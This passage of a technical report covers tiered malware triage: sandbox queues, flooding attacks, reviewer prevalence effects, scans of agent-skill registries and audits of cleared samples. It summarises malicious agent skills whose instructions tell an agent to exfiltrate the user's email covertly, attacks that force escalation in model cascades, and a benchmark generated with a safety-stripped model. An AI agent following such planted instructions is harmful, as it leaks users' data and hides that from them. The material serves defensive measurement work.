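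A large pool of machines has much shorter waits than a small one at the same utilisation, because one of its machines is likely to become free soon. But any pool falls behind when more work arrives than it can handle. In the running example, the first tier escalates 20,930 samples a day, and 73 machines can handle that with room for 94 more. If 5,000 extra samples arrive on one day, 4,906 are left over, and the pool needs 52 days to clear them. With 80 machines, 2,890 are left over, and the pool clears them in less than a day and a half. The seven extra machines help mostly after busy days, so a defender who looks only at average use may think they are unnecessary.

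### What to do with the overflow

Suppose the sandbox can run only 15,000 of the 20,930 escalated samples. If the defender picks those at random, the other 5,930 include about 269 malicious samples and 5,661 benign ones. The defender has four main options:

| Policy | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Release the overflow without running it | 269 malicious samples get through, of which the sandbox would have caught 242 | Users who open them |
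| Hold it until a machine is free | 5,661 benign samples arrive late | Users who are waiting for them |
| Drop it, refusing delivery | 5,661 benign samples never arrive | Their senders and recipients |
| Raise the first tier's threshold for escalation | Some malicious samples get through, but fewer than with random release | Users who open them |

Raising the threshold, as the defender would when the shadow price of a run rises, also releases samples, but only the least suspicious ones.

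The choice between the other policies depends on how much harm a delay does. Suppose again that a miss is as bad as using 1,000 runs and a false alarm is as bad as using 100. Dropping the overflow then does about twice as much harm as releasing it. Holding the overflow is better than releasing it if delaying a benign sample is less bad than using about 40 runs.

A hub for agent skills can usually hold a new skill for a day, since nobody depends on it yet. With Microsoft Defender, a user is waiting for the file, so Defender releases it if the short hold ends without a verdict. Neugschwandtner and colleagues' sandbox dropped the samples it had no capacity to analyze. This lost information, but no user was waiting for those samples.

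### Flooding the queue

An attacker can cause an overflow by sending harmless files that look suspicious. Suppose the pool has 80 machines, the attacker adds 20,000 such files, and the first tier escalates them all. The stream grows by only 2%, but the sandbox's workload almost doubles, to 40,930 samples, of which the pool can run 56%. If the defender chooses at random which samples to run and releases the rest, detections fall from 855 to about 481, although both tiers are as accurate as before.

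If an attacker floods the expensive tier, what they gain depends on the overflow policy. If the defender releases the excess samples, real malware can get through. If the defender holds or drops them, the flood delays or blocks other people's harmless files, which may be what the attacker wants.

Some floods are easy to stop. Storing one verdict per hash means 20,000 identical files need only one run, and limiting runs per sender prevents one account from using the whole budget. But an attacker can generate slightly different files and spread them over many accounts.

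Researchers have measured related attacks on AI systems that, like triage pipelines, save computation by doing less work on easy inputs. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) tested image classifiers that can stop partway through their calculations once they are confident. Slightly altered images reduced the benefit of stopping early by 90% to 100%. When the work was split between a small device and a remote server, the delay was 1.5 to 5 times as long as normal. A single alteration used on many images, rather than tailored to each one, reduced the benefit by only 5% to 45%.

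Ordinary evasion attacks instead made the classifiers give wrong answers, and often made them stop earlier because those answers had high confidence. A test of how well a first tier resists evasion therefore doesn't show how well it resists flooding. Hong and colleagues also found that adversarial training, a common defence in which a model learns from altered examples, gave only limited protection against slowdowns.

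Language-model cascades, which send a question to a small model first and escalate it to a larger one if the first answer seems unreliable, have a similar weakness. The attacks in *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) increased processing cost by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. For comparison, the paper cites a Microsoft service with reported savings of up to 60% from choosing between small and large models. If an attack raised the remaining 40% by 148.9%, the total would be almost exactly the cost of using the large model alone. *RerouteGuard* (2026) examines routers, which choose a model before any model has answered, and reports that attackers with partial knowledge could force escalation close to 90% of the time on two of the four routers tested.

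None of these experiments involved a malware sandbox, the figures for cascades are maximums, and real attackers control only part of the traffic. But someone flooding a malware queue can put anything suspicious into a harmless file, whereas Hong and colleagues' attacker could make only imperceptible changes to each image. OBELISK also slowed down under attack, even though its attackers were only trying to evade detection.

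### Human reviewers

A defender can rent more machines for a busy week, but experienced analysts are much harder to add. Raff and Nicholas cite an estimate that an expert often needs around ten hours to characterise one malicious program, and a survey in which analysts reported needing hours to weeks.

Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 professional analysts from 18 companies. The analysts most often reported examining between 5 and 20 samples a week. The two tiers in the running example flag 1,055 samples a day. At 20 a week, or four per working day, it would take about 264 analysts to examine them all.

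Analysts therefore do their own triage. Many give low priority to variants of known malware. Ten of the 21 analysts also prioritize newer malware. One explained that malware "dies within, oftentimes hours, or at most days", so a sample that has waited too long may no longer be worth examining.

Both practices save time, but they give attackers ways to keep a sample from being analyzed dynamically. An attacker could make a new program resemble an old family, or send a wave of newer samples to push it down the queue. Skipping variants can also leave new control servers undiscovered, as in the ForeCast study.

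The analysts also saved the most demanding methods for difficult samples. All of them used virtual machines, and four repeated the analysis on a physical machine if the malware didn't behave as expected. One described running a sample in a virtual environment, then on a physical machine, and finally taking its code apart by hand, and called this a tiered approach. The interviews show how analysts say they choose samples, but not how often those choices are right. Confidentiality agreements prevented some analysts from describing their companies' procedures.

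### Using reviews to retrain the first tier

A defender can use a review to decide what to do with one file or to improve a classifier for many later files. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) tested the second approach in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, using 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014.

The initial classifier was trained on the first year of data, using both static and dynamic features. Each week after that, it was retrained on all the programs seen so far and tested on the next week's submissions. Most training labels came from antivirus products. A program those products didn't detect could still be labeled malicious if the classifier scored it high enough. Reviewers examined as many of the highest-scoring remaining programs as the budget allowed, and the rest were labeled benign.

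The table shows detection at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

| Average reviews per day | Accuracy of reviewers | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 72% |
| 10 | Always right | 77% |
| 80 | Always right | 89% |
| 80 | Recognise 90% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of benign programs | 82% |

The first ten daily reviews each raised the detection rate by half a percentage point, and the next 70 raised it by about 0.17 points each. The classifier detected 91% when trained with labels that became available only months later. Eighty accurate reviews a day therefore closed nearly all of the gap between the labels available at the time and the much better ones available later. Other studies that use such later labels make a classifier look much better than it would have been in practice, because no defender could have had them in time.

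Miller and colleagues chose the most suspicious files for review because unreviewed files got a benign label anyway, so a review could correct a label only by finding malware. A common alternative is to review the files the classifier is least sure about. Its detection rate, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, was 17 percentage points lower than that of the team's full method, which also included automatic relabelling and gave some reviewers' labels extra weight.

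The researchers simulated the reviewers by revealing a label based on antivirus scans from at least eight months after the program first appeared, and adding random errors to represent reviewers' mistakes. Real reviewers' errors are probably less random. If people repeatedly miss the same well-disguised malware, the classifier will keep learning that it is benign, so the 82% figure may be too optimistic.

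The budget of 80 reviews a day also looks small only because the dataset was small, with about 1,200 different programs per day. Those reviews covered roughly 7% of the programs, and reviewing the same share of 500,000 files would take about 33,000 reviews a day. Miller and colleagues point out that a company could train on a subset instead. Even 80 reviews could take from three hours, at the speed of a cursory look in Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues' study, to 800 hours, at ten hours per file. A reviewer who only has to label a file as malicious or benign should need much less than ten hours, but faster reviews will probably contain more errors.

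### Do reviewers miss more when malware is rare?

People tend to miss a search target more often when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported this prevalence effect in a laboratory experiment in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

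Training doesn't seem to prevent the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that readers missed 30% of cancers when cancer was as rare as in normal clinical practice, but only 12% of the same cancers when it was common.

People are also more likely to miss types of targets that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for illegal items in a game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who sees plenty of common malware might still miss an unusual kind.

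Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion), but there was no significant effect on how well they could distinguish targets from other items (sensitivity). The average shift in criterion may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

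The closest evidence from security is about phishing emails. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock with 30 undergraduates, who did not know how many of the emails were malicious. The students were less accurate when attacks made up 1% of emails than when they made up 5% or 20%.

This is a small study of students, and reading an email is quite different from analysing a program for an hour. A malware analyst has reports and tools, and may investigate a sample more carefully than someone glancing at an X-ray. But an analyst with a long queue can stop too early.

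Caruso and colleagues found that rarity had a stronger effect when participants learned after every answer whether they were right. Security reviewers rarely get such quick feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem. In some experiments where people classified items one at a time without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people began to count more borderline items as targets. Reviewing alerts resembles that task in some ways, so rare malware could lead to more false alarms instead of more misses.

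The share of a reviewer's cases that are malware also depends on where the reviewer works in the pipeline. The table uses the running example, in which 0.1% of the original stream is malicious.

| Samples under review | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the sandbox | 81% |
| Escalated by the first tier | 4.5% |
| Cleared by the sandbox | 0.5% |
| Cleared by the first tier | 0.005% |

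The rarity of malware should cause few misses among reviewers who confirm the sandbox's detections, because most of what they see is malicious. The risk is greatest for reviewers who check cleared samples, because almost all of those are harmless. Flooding can also increase the risk for people who review escalated samples. The 20,000 harmless files in the earlier example would leave them less time per file and, by cutting the malicious share of escalated samples from 4.5% to 2.3%, give them less reason to expect malware.

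### Adding known targets to the queue

Mixing in test items with known answers can counter the prevalence effect. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and tell screeners when they have spotted one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary images contained a T. Adding 50 test images that each contained a T, with feedback after each answer, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary images. False alarms did not increase significantly.

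Later experiments suggested that the test images worked by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback mattered less. In earlier research, people still missed rare targets when they had to wait before answering or when an eye tracker showed them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Using two searchers has given mixed results.

A security team could insert known malware into its review queue in the same way, which would also measure how much its reviewers miss. But at the ratio used in the experiment, one review in six would go to a test item. The team would also need to update the test items regularly, because Becker and colleagues found that the benefit was larger for targets that appeared more often among them. Samples of old malware might do little to help reviewers recognise a new kind.

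## What have tiered scans of real software collections found?

Researchers scanning a real collection have no labels showing which items are malicious, so they can count only those that their pipeline selects and a later check confirms. In 2026 several teams published such scans, mostly of agent skills.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both index skills that developers publish on GitHub, and neither vets them.

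The first tier looked for 14 patterns linked to known attacks, such as collecting passwords, running a script from a remote server, or hiding instructions in comments. Text-search rules checked the scripts. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, also read each skill's instruction file, because harmful instructions can be phrased in too many ways for text-search rules to catch them all. Any skill with at least one match went on to the next tier.

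The team then ran every escalated skill in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, while monitoring software logged network traffic, system calls and file changes. Each skill ran three to five times with different inputs, under a 60-second limit. A skill went to human review if it did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside server or contacting an address that its documentation did not mention. Two of the researchers independently read the logs and code, and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought it at least probably was.

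| Stage | Skills left | Share of previous stage | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | Not applicable | 100% |
| Matched a static pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Behaved suspiciously when run | 762 | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| Confirmed by both reviewers | 157 | 20.6% | 0.16% |

The escalation rate was 4.4%. The team confirmed 157 of the 4,287 escalated skills, a yield of 3.7%. The sandbox filtered out more than four fifths of the escalated skills before they reached the reviewers. Most of the 605 skills the reviewers rejected were legitimate tools with security functions, which Chen and colleagues' static scanner also tended to rank as dangerous.

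The pipeline took about 72 hours on one 64-core server. Running all 98,380 skills once for a minute each, 64 at a time, would take about 26 hours, so machine time alone probably didn't make a filter necessary. Reviewing everything that looked suspicious would have been harder. The next section describes another team that ran skills without filtering them first.

A single publisher uploaded 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills. These 85 imitated well-known brands and shared 26 identical lines, so one signature could have caught them all once somebody had found the first. About 84% of the harmful elements the team labelled were in instruction files and only 8.5% were in executable code, so a first tier that scanned only scripts would have missed most of this evidence. One email skill, for example, contained instructions for the agent to copy every message to an attacker and not to mention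 it.

### The skills the funnel lost

The other 94,093 skills matched no pattern, and the team classed them as likely benign. It ran only a random sample of them, to obtain 150 benign skills for a test set, and replaced 12 on which the reviewers disagreed. Replacing doubtful cases is a reasonable way to build a clean test set, but it makes the sample useless for estimating how many malicious skills the patterns missed. The sample is also small. If 0.5% of the unmatched skills were malicious, the patterns would have missed about 470, three times the confirmed total, but a random sample of 150 would contain none of them about half the time.

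The second tier may have missed even more. Two researchers audited 413 of the team's 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds, 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session, and 4.9% were legitimate security tools.

If the first two groups are all malware, about 3,900 of the unconfirmed candidates are malicious, the static patterns had a precision of about 95%, and the sandbox and reviewers together missed 96% of the malware they received. Such high precision is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that static patterns cannot separate malicious code from ordinary functions. The audit may have counted too much as malware, because code that waits for a condition can be harmless and nobody saw these triggers fire. The candidates could still include anywhere from 157 to about 4,100 malicious skills.

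Liu and colleagues also report that the full pipeline had a precision of 99.6% on 300 labelled skills. But they drew the malicious half from skills the pipeline had already confirmed and the benign half from skills that had matched no pattern, so the test left out the hard cases, such as security tools that matched a pattern and behaved suspiciously. The registry maintainers provided better evidence when they reviewed the 157 reports and removed every reported skill.

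### Why MalSkills had a higher yield

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, scanned 150,108 different skills from seven registries without running any. Their system, MalSkills, lists the sensitive operations in a skill's scripts, instructions and settings and traces how data moves between them. A language model then judges the connected operations. In their example, a settings file copies cloud passwords into a folder of diagnostic data and a script uploads the folder, which steals the passwords even though each step could be part of ordinary troubleshooting.

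MalSkills flagged 620 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of them, a yield of 65% compared with 3.7% in Liu and colleagues' earlier study. Much of the difference arises because the two teams counted flags at different stages. Liu and colleagues counted skills that matched a pattern and still needed further checks, while MalSkills flagged a skill only after the language model had processed the evidence. A closer comparison is with the 762 skills that reached Liu and colleagues' reviewers, of which 21% were confirmed.

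The standards of proof and the collections also differed. Wang and colleagues' reviewers could confirm a skill by reading it, so dormant attacks counted. Attackers had recently run large campaigns on ClawHub, the hub for the agent OpenClaw, where reviewers confirmed 230 of 252 flagged skills (91%). On the other six registries, they confirmed 170 of 368 (46%).

A scanner can raise its yield by clearing more doubtful skills, so a high yield does not mean that it misses few malicious ones. On a benchmark of 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, MalSkills had 92% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. At that rate, the large scan would have produced about 7,500 false alarms, but reviewers found 220. Wang and colleagues note that they cannot calculate the scan's exact false-positive rate because they don't know how many cleared skills were benign. If malicious skills are rare, it must have been close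 to 0.15%. Since the false-positive rate was so much lower in the registries than on the benchmark, recall may also have differed from 92%.

Three of the registries, ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory, already screened uploads or claimed to. MalSkills found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on them, although the platforms had not yet confirmed the reports. So malware was getting past these checks, but we can't tell from this figure what share they stopped, because blocked uploads never appear in the collection.

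Wang and colleagues also tested the earlier pipeline. They could retrieve only 57 of its 157 confirmed malicious skills, and when they reran the published software, it detected 6 of them. On their own benchmark, it caught 9 of the 100 malicious skills. They point out that the pipeline's creators built it for a measurement study, not as a finished detector. The benchmark also consisted entirely of attacks on ClawHub, which the earlier study had not scanned. Even so, the results give reason to suspect that the earlier study missed many malicious skills.

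### Reducing what the costly tier reads

The first tier can also choose which parts of an item the second tier examines. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) ran a very small language model on each skill and measured its attention, the internal weight that a model gives to each piece of text. They sent only the passages with the most attention to a larger model, which judged whether the skill was malicious. This found about as many malicious skills as having the larger model read everything, with 2.8 times fewer input tokens per skill.

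One paper reports a scan of about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces. People reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 (36%) as malicious. The paper gives a precision of 83%, but that doesn't follow from these counts. Including the 80 offensive security tools that the reviewers also found would raise the figure only to 59%.

Package registries have the same problem with long files. In June 2026, attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, a package with over 100,000 weekly downloads on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. They encoded their code as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers in a 4.5-megabyte file. Many language models cannot read a file that large, and scanners often skip such files.

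*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shortens JavaScript files before a language model reads them. The tool decodes disguised code, separates out bundled libraries, keeps the code that could affect sensitive operations, and abbreviates long strings and lists. Most of this is static, but the tool runs small pieces of code in a sandbox when decoding requires it.

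Four researchers who work for or with Socket, a company that sells package scanning, tested a preprocessing step that shortens files before analysis. They used 512 large files, three language models and two types of scanner. The scanners could analyse between 69% and 86% of the files without shortening, and at least 98.8% with it. The share of malware missed fell by up to 18.6 percentage points. The total cost of analysis fell by 34.6%, including preprocessing, which took a median of 30 seconds per file. These files were the largest tenth of the collection, and savings grew with file size, so a whole registry would probably save a smaller percentage. Like any first tier, the shortening step also limits recall.

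On PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, maintainers' time was the scarce resource. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 packages, with the detector tuned to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each day, the detector flagged an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, so people had to vet fewer than five packages out of about 2,500. In a second trial, the team monitored 1,596 packages used by one company and allowed a false-positive rate of 10%, which produced only 1.24 false alarms a day. The same reviewers can therefore use a much lower detection threshold when there are fewer packages to screen.

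### What a confirmed count can establish

The four scans look surprisingly consistent when each confirmed count is divided by the size of the collection.

| Scan | Items | Reviewed by people | Confirmed malicious | Share of reviewed items | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, skills | 98,380 | 762 | 157 | 21% | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues, skills | 150,108 | 620 | 400 | 65% | 0.27% |
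| Etteib and colleagues, skills | about 134,000 | 359 | 131 | 36% | 0.10% |
| *One Detector Fits All*, PyPI packages | 91,949 | about 166 | about 92 | 55% | 0.10% |

Each figure in the last column is the base rate multiplied by the pipeline's overall recall, which none of the scans measured. Liu and colleagues' confirmed count is consistent with a base rate of about 0.2% if their pipeline caught 80% of malicious skills, or about 1.8% if it caught 9%, as on Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

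The figures are also less consistent than they look. On skills.rest, Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.08% of skills, while Wang and colleagues confirmed 0.6% of a smaller set collected later. Different scanners, dates and standards of proof could all have contributed to this sevenfold gap. Excluding a single uploader, the publisher of the 85 brand imitations, would also cut Liu and colleagues' share from 0.16% to 0.07%.

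A confirmed count establishes a minimum if the labels are right, but they often aren't. For *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three experts recheck 7,787 npm package versions that earlier datasets and security advisories listed as malicious. The experts rejected 1,367 of them, or 18%. The recheck was itself tiered, since two static tools located the sensitive operations and the experts judged only those places. It took about 287 expert-hours, a little over two minutes per package.

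Field scans are therefore good evidence of the presence and behavior of malicious items, and of how much work a pipeline leaves for reviewers. To measure recall, researchers need malicious items identified without the scanner being tested.

### Using a sandbox to establish labels

One solution is to make the malicious items and check that they work. In *MalSkillBench*, an overlapping team (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model with its safety refusals removed to write malicious skills covering 108 combinations of attack type, harmful behaviour and hiding place. For each skill, the model also listed signs that would show the attack had worked, such as contact with a particular domain.

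A coding agent in a sandbox then received a harmless request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. The skill entered the benchmark if the record of the run contained one of the listed signs, or if a second language model was at least 70% confident that the intended behaviour had occurred. Otherwise the first model could rewrite it, using feedback from the failed run. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The team added 703 malicious skills found on ClawHub that two researchers labelled by hand, 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, and 4,000 popular skills that it treated as benign.

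Here the sandbox is used only to confirm an action that the team already expects, which is easier than discovering what an unknown skill does, as triage requires. The sandbox check works best for attacks that use code, because they leave system calls. Attacks that only manipulate the agent's instructions leave none, so their labels depend mainly on the second model's judgement. A skill also passed if the agent recognised the attack and refused, which shows that the skill contains an attack but not that it would succeed. Two reviewers agreed with the labels of all 300 generated skills that they checked, though they could see the evidence from the runs.

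With these labels, the team could compare each scanner's recall on the full set with its recall on the ClawHub skills alone.

| Scanner | Recall, all 3,944 malicious skills | Recall, 703 skills from ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 22% | 88% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29% | 77% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87% | 74% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 93% | 98% |

VirusTotal goes from one of the worst scanners to one of the best. Two accounts had uploaded 81% of the ClawHub skills, and 87% of these skills delivered malware, typically by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99% of the skills that did this but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. A registry that chose its scanner by recent catches might therefore be poorly protected if the next campaign used a different attack. Averages over the full set don't reflect how often each attack type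 occurs, because Guo and colleagues deliberately spread the generated skills across types.

Runtime verification also affects which attacks the benchmark contains. Each run lasted at most six minutes, and some of the 543 candidates that failed may have been working attacks that needed more time or a different trigger. High recall on the generated skills is therefore weak evidence of high recall on dormant attacks, like those Liu and colleagues suspected were among their unconfirmed candidates.

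## How can anyone know what the first tier let through?

In most pipelines, only escalated samples get a thorough check, so nobody finds out which of the cleared samples were malicious. Recall calculated from the checked samples alone is too high. Medical researchers call this error verification bias. It arises when doctors verify positive test results more often than negative ones. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* reports that verification bias was the most frequent source of bias in the studies it covers of thyroid tests, some of which were AI models.

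In the running example, the first tier escalates 950 of 1,000 malicious samples and clears the other 50. If analysts label every escalated sample correctly, their records contain only those 950 malicious samples, so the first tier's measured recall is 100% instead of 95%. If it had escalated only 400, its measured recall would still be 100%.

A team makes a similar mistake if it reports the sandbox's conditional recall of 90% as the recall of the whole pipeline, which is 85.5%.

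### Correcting the figure

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the usual correction with an invented cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan and 400 a normal one. Doctors biopsy 75 of the patients with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers. They biopsy 40 of the patients with normal scans and find 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

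But the doctors checked three quarters of the abnormal scans and only a tenth of the normal ones. Each cancer they found after a normal scan therefore represents ten, while each one after an abnormal scan represents 1.33:

corrected recall = (50 × 100/75) / (50 × 100/75 + 5 × 400/40) = 67/117 = 57%

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the choice of whom to check did not depend on who was ill. In malware triage, it fails if analysts check cleared files mainly because customers complained about them, since those files are more likely than other cleared files to be malicious.

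The corrected figure also depends heavily on a few cases. If the doctors had found two cancers after normal scans instead of five, corrected recall would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported corrected recall of 100%. They calculate that a single missed case would have reduced this to 70%.

### Auditing cleared samples at random

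A defender can find out what the first tier misses by picking cleared samples at random and examining them thoroughly. If the miss rate *m* is the share of cleared samples that are malicious, the chance that *n* randomly chosen samples include no malicious ones is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. So if an audit of *n* samples finds no malicious ones, the defender can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

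To bound the miss rate at 0.1%, analysts must therefore review 3,000 cleared samples and find no malicious ones. This would take about 113 hours at two and a quarter minutes per sample, the time analysts needed for a cursory look. Even then, up to 979 of the 979,070 cleared samples could be malicious, more than the 950 malicious samples that the first tier escalated. The table shows the recall that each clean audit would guarantee, assuming the defender knows about the 950.

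| Reviews, all clean | Highest plausible miss rate | Highest plausible number of misses | Lowest plausible first-tier recall | Chance of a clean audit with 50 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,791 | 9% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 979 | 49% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 98 | 91% | 21% |

A tiny miss rate can therefore accompany poor recall when malware is rare. An audit of 3,000 samples is also too small to estimate recall well in this example, because each malicious sample it finds adds 326 to the estimated number missed. True recall is 95%, but the estimate is 100% if the audit finds no malicious samples and 74% if it finds one.

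Pooling audits over time works better. The daily 1% random checks discussed earlier as a deterrent would cover about 294,000 cleared samples in 30 days, including about 15 malicious ones. If the checks detected all 15, the defender could estimate first-tier recall at 95%, with a plausible range of 92% to 97%. The estimate assumes neither the first tier nor the malware changed much during the month.

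A defender should also decide in advance how many audits to run. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a similar test in legal document review, where a team stops reading once a random sample of the unread documents contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, the team often retrains its software and tests again. Repeating the test until it passes biases the result, because the process tends to stop after a lucky sample. For example, a first tier with a miss rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing one audit of 3,000 samples. If retraining doesn't help, its chance of passing at least one of ten such audits is 40%.

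### Looking harder where misses are likely

A stratified audit divides the cleared samples into groups, checks some groups more heavily, and weights the results by group size. Suppose 79,070 cleared samples scored just below the escalation threshold and include 40 of the 50 misses, while the other 900,000 scored much lower and include 10. Auditing 2,000 samples from the first group and 1,000 from the second finds one malicious sample on average, compared with 0.15 for 3,000 chosen from the whole pile. The estimate also varies less, because each malicious sample found in the first group represents only about 40 samples.

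The disadvantage is a weaker guarantee for the low-scoring group. If only 1,000 samples there are reviewed and all are clean, the defender still can't rule out a miss rate of 0.3%, which would mean 2,700 malicious samples. An attacker who knows how to get a very low score would put malware in that group, so the group still needs a substantial share of the checks.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, show how much the weighting can matter. They used language models to scan records of AI agents taking tests, looking for flaws in the tests themselves. People then graded samples of the flagged and unflagged records. The graders found 20 records with an ambiguous answer format, and a scanner based on GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of them (70%). But the graders had checked a much larger share of the flagged records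 than of the unflagged ones. After weighting to correct for this, the scanner's estimated recall was 25% (95% confidence interval 13% to 51%).

In importance sampling, a defender gives each sample its own chance of selection based on its score, instead of using a few groups, and weights each find by the inverse of that chance. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined this method with stratification in simulated audits of a model that was wrong on 0.44% of 342,035 items. With 500 labels, stratification alone was about 2.6 times as efficient as random sampling, and the combination was 6.3 times as efficient. A random audit would have needed around 3,200 labels to be as accurate as the combination.

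The benefit of importance sampling depends on how well the scores predict errors. On a small breast cancer dataset, where the scores predicted errors poorly, importance sampling alone did no better than random sampling. Errors in the larger test were also about 86 times as common as malware is among the cleared samples in the running example.

For agent skills, a scanner's discarded findings may be a better guide to what it missed than its final score. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examined why detectors missed malicious skills. In modes that used a language model, 64% to 90% of the misses occurred because the detector rated a finding as too minor or a later review dismissed or filtered it. Cleared skills with such findings in their logs would be worth checking heavily.

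### What 140 clean readings can prove

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, studied 6,309 agent skills from the marketplaces skillsmp and ClawHub. They chose the skills by popularity, leaving out the most and least popular, and ran all but three, whatever static analysis had found. By contrast, the earlier funnel of 98,380 skills ran few beyond the 4.4% that matched a static pattern.

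A language model first read all the files in each skill. An agent then used the skill in a sandbox, and for most skills a model from a different company judged the record of the run. The system labelled 206 skills malicious, 132 suspicious and 5,971 benign.

Reviewers picked 140 of the benign skills at random and read every file in them. They found no missed threats, which gives an upper bound of about 2.1% on the share of benign verdicts that are wrong. Across all 5,971 benign verdicts, that allows up to about 126 missed threats, compared with 206 malicious verdicts. Even if all 206 are right, the scan may have caught as little as 62% of the malicious skills, though it may also have caught all of them. Lowering the bound to 20 missed threats would require reading about 900 randomly chosen benign skills and finding no threats in any of them.

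The result also depended on how the team settled doubtful cases. Reviewers made two plausible claims that a threat had been missed, but the lead reviewer checked the files and rejected both. In one case, a supposed device fingerprint turned out to be a random identifier. If one claim had stood, the bound would have risen to about 3.3%, or 200 skills.

The 206 malicious verdicts are uncertain because they are model scores above a threshold and the human review of flagged skills was unfinished. Pandey and colleagues therefore give no precision figure. When they scanned 89 skills again, only 84% got the same verdict. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat contained openly offensive security tools, which may have legitimate users. Three of the five researchers work for Metano Labs, the company that built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it. The sample doesn't represent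 either marketplace as a whole, and one publisher contributed 266 of the skills.

### What reading and running each found

The team ran both suspicious and harmless-looking skills in the sandbox, so it could compare what static analysis and the sandbox each flagged. It counted threats, meaning signs of malicious intent, separately from risks. For example, a skill that can read private data and send it over the internet is a risk even if its author means no harm.

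| Flagged by | Threats | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis and sandbox | 11 | 978 |
| Static analysis only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Sandbox only | 33 | 708 |
| Either | 336 | 3,339 |

The two phases disagreed on 97% of the skills that either flagged as a threat and on 71% of those that either flagged as a risk. If static analysis had decided which skills to run, the sandbox would never have run 33 of the 44 skills it flagged as threats. Some of those 33 may not be malicious, because the sandbox phase reported only three kinds of threat, and the team already knew that two of them produced false alarms.

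Some of the disagreement arises because static analysis looks for what a skill could do, while the sandbox records only what it does during a session. Static analysis found that half the skills could reach a shell, the interface an agent uses to run commands on a computer. The sandbox recorded shell use for only 518 skills, or about one in twelve. A single session uses few of a skill's abilities, so Pandey and colleagues treat what they observed as a minimum.

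However, those 518 cases may not reflect what the skills did. Most skills ran without a control, which is a run of the same agent without the skill. In the smaller group that had one, the agent also used a shell in every control run. The sandbox also recorded reads of environment settings for exactly 518 skills, and a second static model analysed the same number, so the figure may partly reflect how the team processed one batch.

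### An audit can miss things too

The rule of three assumes that the audit recognises every malicious sample it examines. If it recognises only a share *s* of them, the bound becomes:

highest plausible miss rate = 3 / (*n* × *s*)

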